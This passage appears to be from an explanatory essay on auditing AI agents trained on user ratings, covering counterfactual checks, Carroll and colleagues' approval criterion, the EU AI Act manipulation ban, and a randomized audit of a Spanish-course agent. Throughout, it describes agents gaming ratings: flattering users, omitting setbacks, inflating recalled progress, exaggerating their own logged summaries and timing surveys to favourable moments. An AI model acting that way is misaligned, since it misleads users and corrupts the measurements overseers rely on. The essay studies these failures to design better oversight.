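Later approval can still be worth something. A patient who has recovered from depression approves of her therapy, and the therapy produced that approval too. The difference from Alice seems to be that the patient could learn exactly what the therapist did, and why, without feeling cheated. A developer could test for something similar by showing the learner the comforting message next to her unchanged score, telling her that the assistant had the score and left it out, and asking whether she is still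 glad it wrote to her that way. Some people would say yes. This test would detect approval that depends on missing facts, but not approval that depends on changed standards. If the assistant has persuaded her that scores don't matter, seeing the score won't bother her.

### Whether the agent would say it without a rating

An honest friend would tell the learner the same thing whether or not the learner was about to grade him. A developer can test whether an agent does the same by telling it, for a random half of users, that no survey will follow, and for the other half that one will. Suppose the agent mentions a setback in 40% of its final messages to the first group and 25% of those to the second. Because the groups were random, the expected survey caused the difference.

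An agent can pass this check and still have the problem. If training on ratings has made it flattering in general, it will flatter users who will never rate it as much as those who will, so the check will find no gap. A better comparison is with a second agent that had the same training except for the ratings. This takes more resources, but it shows how training on ratings changed the agent's behavior.

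The check also can't separate good messages from bad ones. A coming survey might be the only reason an assistant tells a user that it cancelled her duplicate subscription, but she would still be better informed. Another assistant might tell comforting falsehoods when no rating is expected, as kind people sometimes do. The comparison is best at detecting that the rating is changing the agent's behaviour, and somebody then has to read the messages to judge them.

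### Approval by every version of the user

Carroll and colleagues try to avoid choosing between the user's earlier and later standards by requiring all of them to agree. They call a way of behaving $\pi$ "unambiguously desirable" if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing, and $\Theta$ contains every state of mind the person could come to have, each with its own standards. $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score for the whole course of events by the standards of state $\theta$. An agent may influence her only if, by the standards of every state in $\Theta$, the result would score at least as high as if the agent did nothing.

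This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but also the AI personal trainer, because the two cases have the same numbers.

The test gives a veto to every version of the user on its list, including those the user would become only through manipulation. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to recognise invented stories. The conspiracy theorist he might have become would object, so the test forbids it. Adding versions can only shrink the set of permitted actions. If each version independently had a 90% chance of approving some piece of help, ten versions would all approve about 35% of the time and fifty about 0.5% of the time. Real versions of one person agree more than that, but a single objection is still enough to block the help.

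In another respect the test is too lenient. It compares the agent with no agent, rather than with a more honest one. The scores below are invented:

| Standard | No assistant | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to learn Spanish | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| She wants to feel good about the month | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| She wants to be left in peace | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If only the first two standards are possible, both assistants pass, because each is better than doing nothing by both standards. Carroll and colleagues would break ties by discarding any option that is worse than another permitted option by at least one standard and better by none. This rule keeps the flattering assistant because it does better than the other assistant by the second standard. If the third standard is also possible, neither assistant passes and only doing nothing is allowed.

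Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may permit nothing else in many settings, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. They also note that the purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot is to influence its users. They hope that AI systems might help people in acceptable ways without a theory of whose standards count, as people already do for each other.

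### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

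*Recital 29*, published by the European Commission, explains that significant harm means important damage to health, psychological health or finances, which can build up over time. The company doesn't have to intend the harm for the ban to apply. Disclosing a technique doesn't automatically exempt it, since the ban also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist. Lawful psychological treatment is exempt if it follows medical standards, such as getting explicit consent, and ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

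The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without an intention to manipulate, so on that reading the word "purposefully" does not exempt an agent that learned to manipulate by accident. The recital does allow for distortion from outside factors that a company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A developer that trains an agent on user ratings would struggle to use that excuse, because it chose the reward and published experiments have already shown such training leading to manipulation.

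The manipulation ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act but did not change the wording on manipulation. The amendment added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office, the EU's own supervisor, powers to inspect companies, fine them and charge daily penalties until they comply. According to the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which would include the main assistants from the large AI companies. National authorities supervise most others. The fine for breaking the manipulation ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide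 to the Act.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that regulators have to judge each case on its details. Most gaming of ratings probably falls outside the ban. A learner who is swayed to give five stars instead of three has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but it does her no significant harm. Paying $400 for another useless course would harm her more, though perhaps not enough for the ban to apply. The ban would be more likely to apply if an AI diet coach convinced a man with diabetes that its plan was working, and he stopped checking his blood sugar as a result.

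## Whether records made at the time can check recollection

A man with diabetes who writes down his blood sugar every morning can check an AI coach's account of his month against those readings. The readings from the second week stay the same even if the coach may have changed how he remembers it. On the third view, developers should rely on records like these, made at the time, instead of a user's rating given weeks later.

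### Four kinds of record

A baseline measurement records a user's starting point, before the agent has helped her. For the Spanish learner, it is the language test on day 1. The test takes one sitting, plus another at the end for comparison, but a developer that forgets the first one can't measure the baseline later.

People usually fill in a diary once each evening, covering the whole day. In experience sampling, they report several times a day what they are doing and how they feel at that moment. According to *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, participants in most studies receive six prompts a day for a week. Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 626 European adults an average of 11.5 short surveys a day (*Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*). Each survey took about two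 minutes, so answering all of them would have taken about 23 minutes a day.

The instructions for the day reconstruction method (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004, *The Day Reconstruction Method (DRM)*) ask people to divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and make private notes on each. People open a second envelope only after they finish these notes. It contains questions about when each episode began and ended, what they were doing, who was with them and how strongly they felt each of 12 feelings. Seeing those questions earlier could affect which episodes they write down.

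| Method | What the user reports | How often | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline measurement | A test score, price or symptom before the help begins | Once, then again at the end | One sitting each time |
| Evening diary | How the day went | Once a day | One short form |
| Experience sampling | What she is doing and feeling now | Often six times a day for a week | About two minutes per prompt |
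| Day reconstruction | Each episode of the previous day | Once for each day studied | 45 to 75 minutes |

Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments*, had the same 90 Americans, all aged 50 or older, report their feelings through experience sampling, evening diaries and the reconstruction of a single day. Participants answered 71% of the experience-sampling prompts and completed 99% of the evening diaries. These two methods gave almost the same average happiness over the week, with a correlation of 0.95. Reconstructing a single day gave averages that correlated at 0.80 with experience sampling, but was much worse at showing how feelings rose and fell.

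A developer that only wants to know how a learner felt on average could therefore ask her 30 evening questions instead of sending 180 prompts. But evening questions give an agent slightly more room to influence her answers, because a chat at dinner could change how she sums up the whole day.

### Holidays as lived and as remembered

Before a three-week cycling tour of California, 5% of the riders expected to be disappointed. During the tour, 61% said they were. A week later, only 11% remembered being disappointed, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

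In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) tested whether people's choices follow their experience or their memory of it. They gave 41 students handheld computers that prompted them at seven random moments a day throughout their holidays, which lasted eight days on average. The students also answered questions before they left, a few days after they returned and about four weeks after the break. A week after that, they said how much they would like to take the same trip again.

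The students remembered enjoying the holiday more than they had reported at the time. They also remembered more unpleasant feelings, perhaps because people forget the many moments when nothing much happened. When Wirtz and colleagues analysed expectations, reports during the trip and later memories together, only the memories independently predicted how much the students wanted to repeat the trip. The experience still mattered because it strongly shaped those memories.

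The sample was small, and people who want to repeat a trip may not book one. Barnes, Mattsson and Sørensen (2017), in *Remembered Experiences and Revisit Intentions*, found a similar pattern among visitors to a safari park, whose longer-term memories had the strongest effect on their intention to return.

These results give developers a good commercial reason to collect delayed ratings, which should predict who will renew a subscription. They also give another reason not to treat return visits as proof that the ratings are right. If ratings and renewals both follow a rosy memory, they will agree whether or not the agent helped. People's answers to prompts during the holiday came closer to measuring experienced utility, but were worse at predicting what they wanted to do next.

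There was also some sign that students who had expected a better holiday remembered a better one than they had reported during the trip, which fits the effect of the labels on the self-help tapes.

### Asking people how they were before

Suppose the learner rates her Spanish 6 out of 10 on both day 1 and day 30. She may have improved even though the two records seem to show that she learned nothing. On day 1 she may have thought that Spanish was mostly vocabulary, and since then she has learned that verbs matter too. By her current standard, her Spanish on day 1 was a 3.

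Researchers call a change in a person's standards "response shift". *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to work on educational measurement by G. S. Howard and colleagues in the 1970s. To correct for the shift, they asked people at the end of a course to rate how they were before it, so that the before and after ratings would use the same standard. Evaluators call this a retrospective pretest.

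But the learner might also say 3 because she assumes the course must have worked, as the students on the useless study-skills course seem to have done. An invented conversation in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Six months after prostate surgery, a patient rates his health at 5 out of 10 and remembers it as 9 before the operation. The doctor's file shows that he said 3 at the time. He has improved by two points according to the file, but got worse by four according to his memory. He explains that he hadn't known how bad the symptoms could get, which is response shift. He had also forgotten how anxious he used to be, which is an ordinary failure of memory.

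The choice of baseline can decide whether a treatment appears to work. In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, patients with new dentures recalled their earlier quality of life as lower than they had rated it at the time. The dentures appeared to help only when the recalled baseline was used instead of the original one. The researchers preferred the recalled baseline, but acknowledged that patients might have lowered it because they expected good dentures to help.

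*Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) reports evidence for both sides from 139 people on a leadership course for managers. A week before the course, everyone took a test, choosing the best response to each of 20 work situations. Some also rated their own skills when the course began, and everyone rated their present and past skills when it ended about four days later. They gave these two final ratings either in separate surveys or side by side.

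The managers' self-ratings from the start of the course had almost no correlation with the test. Their recalled ratings correlated with it at about 0.4 when they had rated themselves at the start and used separate surveys at the end. The managers apparently had to learn what good leadership involved before they could judge how good they had been at it, which favours response shift.

But the managers also rated how absorbing their work was, which the course didn't cover, and these ratings seemed to improve too. This false improvement was about 0.4 standard deviations when the past and present ratings were side by side. It was smallest in the group with an initial rating and separate surveys, at 0.23, which could have been due to chance. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so these estimates are imprecise.

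A recalled baseline can correlate well with a test and still be badly wrong on average. If every learner remembers her starting score as eight points lower than it was, the remembered scores will correlate perfectly with the real ones, but the developer will credit the agent with eight points of progress that never happened. Nimon and colleagues recommend separate surveys, a self-rating at the start where possible, and some other evidence to check the answers against. In the language course, the test provides that evidence because its marking doesn't change when the learner's standards do.

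### An audit of the language-course agent

A developer could run an experiment to find out whether its agent makes users imagine progress. On day 1, all learners would take a test marked out of 100 without being told their score. On day 20, software would randomly assign half of them to keep talking to the agent and the other half to have no contact with it until after a survey. On day 30, everyone would take a second test of equal difficulty. An outside company would then run the survey, asking learners what they think they scored on day 1 before showing them their second score.

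Suppose the averages come out like this:

| | No contact | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score on day 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded score on day 30 | 52 | 52 |
| Recalled starting score | 49 | 42 |
| Recorded improvement | 2 | 2 |
| Improvement implied by recall | 3 | 10 |
| Imagined improvement | 1 | 8 |

Both groups really improved by two points. Learners without contact imagine one extra point, which may be the usual tendency to look down on one's past self. Learners with contact imagine eight extra points. Because chance decided who kept talking to the agent, the contact caused the difference:

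$$(10-2)-(3-2)=7.$$

Training could exploit those seven points because they depend on what the agent does. Response shift doesn't explain them, since the question was about marks on a fixed test and contact moved the learners' answers further from the marks they got.

The audit should also ask each learner to rate the agent's help before asking about scores, to check whether the false memory raises the rating. Comparing recalled scores doesn't show which part of the contact caused the false memory. A third group could receive the same number of messages from a neutral script, to check whether any regular contact would have the same effect. Someone should also read the agent's messages.

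Taking the first test might affect how people learn or remember. The developer can check this by excusing a random quarter of the learners from the test and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

### How many people, and who goes missing

For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, when answers vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people. If the recalled scores vary by 20 points, detecting the seven-point difference takes

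$$\frac{16\times 20^2}{7^2}\approx 131$$

people in each group. Detecting a difference of two points would take 1,600.

The developer also needs to check that contact didn't teach people more Spanish. If real gains vary by 10 points from person to person, 131 people per group leave a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, which is larger than the whole recorded improvement. A careful developer would therefore want more people than the recall question alone requires.

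The study should also recruit more people than it needs. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, calculated that they needed 278 students for an experience-sampling experiment. They got 474 to fill in the first survey, but only 318 went on to the first week of prompts, partly because of trouble with the app.

Losing people matters most when one group loses more than the other. Suppose the audit starts with 200 learners in each group, and 180 without contact finish but only 150 with contact do. Perhaps the agent annoyed the learners who remembered their progress accurately, and they left. To see how much this could matter, the developer can ask what the 30 extra missing learners would have had to say to remove the difference. They would have to bring the contact group's average recalled score up from 42 to 49:

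$$\frac{150\times 42+30x}{180}=49,\qquad x=84.$$

The real average on day 1 was 50, so it is hard to believe that these 30 would have remembered an average of 84. If the difference were only one or two points, the same dropouts could easily explain it. The developer also has everyone's first test score, so it can check whether the learners who left were unusual at the start. Learners who break the rules and talk to the agent should still be counted in their randomly assigned group, because they are probably different from the rest.

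### What the records miss

Asking a learner every day whether she has practised may make her practise more. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* finds the best evidence for such effects in studies that ask people about their behaviour or give them pedometers. The updated review *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* describes the effect of questions as small on average and very variable. Some studies that found no effect probably went unpublished.

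Questions about feelings seem less likely to change what they measure. Ottenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 313 students to receive either three or nine prompts a day for a week. Mood showed no trend in either group, but both groups became more certain about what they were feeling, by about the same amount.

Repeated questions can also change how people answer. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared 315 adults' reports of how active they had been with readings from sensors on their thighs. Reports about the previous two hours drifted away from the sensor readings over the week, but the researchers found no such drift in reports about the previous five minutes. In the audit, both groups would get the same questions, so most of these effects would cancel out. They wouldn't if a developer compared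 diary users with everyone else.

Skipped prompts are a more serious problem. Participants in Bouchan and colleagues' study answered 63% of their surveys, and fewer at weekends and in the evening. The average response rate across 477 articles is higher, at 79%, but most of those studies were short. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, found that the response rate among 196 students fell from 88.9% to 70% over 14 weeks. Surprise bonuses didn't help, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card. Toledo and colleagues got answers to 93% of their prompts, but offered up to $200 for one week.

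A diary with a 70% response rate can still contain a large error. Suppose a learner has ten good evenings and ten frustrating ones. She fills in her diary on nine of the good evenings but only five of the frustrating ones, because after a frustrating evening she would sometimes rather not think about Spanish. The diary then shows 64% good evenings instead of 50%. If the agent's behaviour affects which evenings she skips, training it on the diary would reward behaviour that makes her skip the frustrating ones.

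Momentary records also miss benefits that take time to appear. A prompt on day 12 can't show that the learner will get a better job next year because she speaks Spanish. A second baseline comparison after six months or a year would capture some of these later benefits, and the developer could afford to run one with a small random sample of users.

### Keeping the agent away from the log

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested three exercise-coaching chatbots on 13 people over six weeks. Participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions. The sample is too small to show which version worked best, but a developer who saw only the ratings might have picked a different chatbot than one who saw only the step counts.

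The chatbots in this study also asked the check-in questions themselves, including whether the user had done the planned exercise and how it had felt. They then stored their own summaries of the conversations and used them to choose what to talk about next. This is a sensible design for a coach, but if training rewarded the coach according to those summaries, it could improve its score by exaggerating what users had done, such as by writing "completed most of the plan" about someone who went for one walk.

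An agent that times the prompts can do the same without writing anything false. Bouchan and colleagues used a system that could send a survey automatically after someone had been sitting for 20 minutes. An agent allowed to set such a rule could send a survey whenever the learner finishes an exercise without mistakes. As with survey requests, separate software should set the times in advance.

The agent needs to read some records, since it can't teach well without knowing which verbs the learner gets wrong, but it doesn't need to edit them. The course software could log lessons and test scores automatically, and a company with no stake in the results could hold a copy that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The developer shouldn't hold the only copy, because it may also benefit when the agent scores well.

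Diaries are more private, and people may not write honestly if they expect the agent or its developer to read them. Day reconstruction is a good model because people keep their notes and hand over only their answers. The learner could likewise keep her diary on her own phone and consult it before she rates the agent. If the software shows her old entries, it should show all of them or a random selection, so that nobody can pick out only the positive ones.

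### Setting the reward or only checking it

A developer could go further and reward the agent for the recorded gain instead of the delayed rating. Where a fair test exists, a learner's false memory of day 1 would then no longer affect the reward. But the agent could raise its reward by teaching only what the test covers, as some of the calculus professors may have done. It could also lower the first score by telling users not to bother trying on day 1. Rewarding diary entries is riskier still, since the agent can influence the learner's mood just before she writes them. Every user would also have to keep records, even those who only wanted a restaurant booking.

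Using the records only for an audit avoids most of these problems. A few hundred paid volunteers can keep the records properly, and the agent gets no reward for changing what they write. If the audit finds seven points of imagined improvement, the developer can stop training on ratings that follow this kind of contact, or change how the agent talks to users and repeat the audit.

The audit becomes less reliable if the developer keeps trying new versions until one passes. Suppose it audits 20 versions that all inflate users' memories, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

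$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

The developer would then release an agent selected for passing the audit, much as if it had been trained to pass. Before relying on a pass, the developer should repeat the audit on new users with a different test, and count the second result whether the agent passes or fails.
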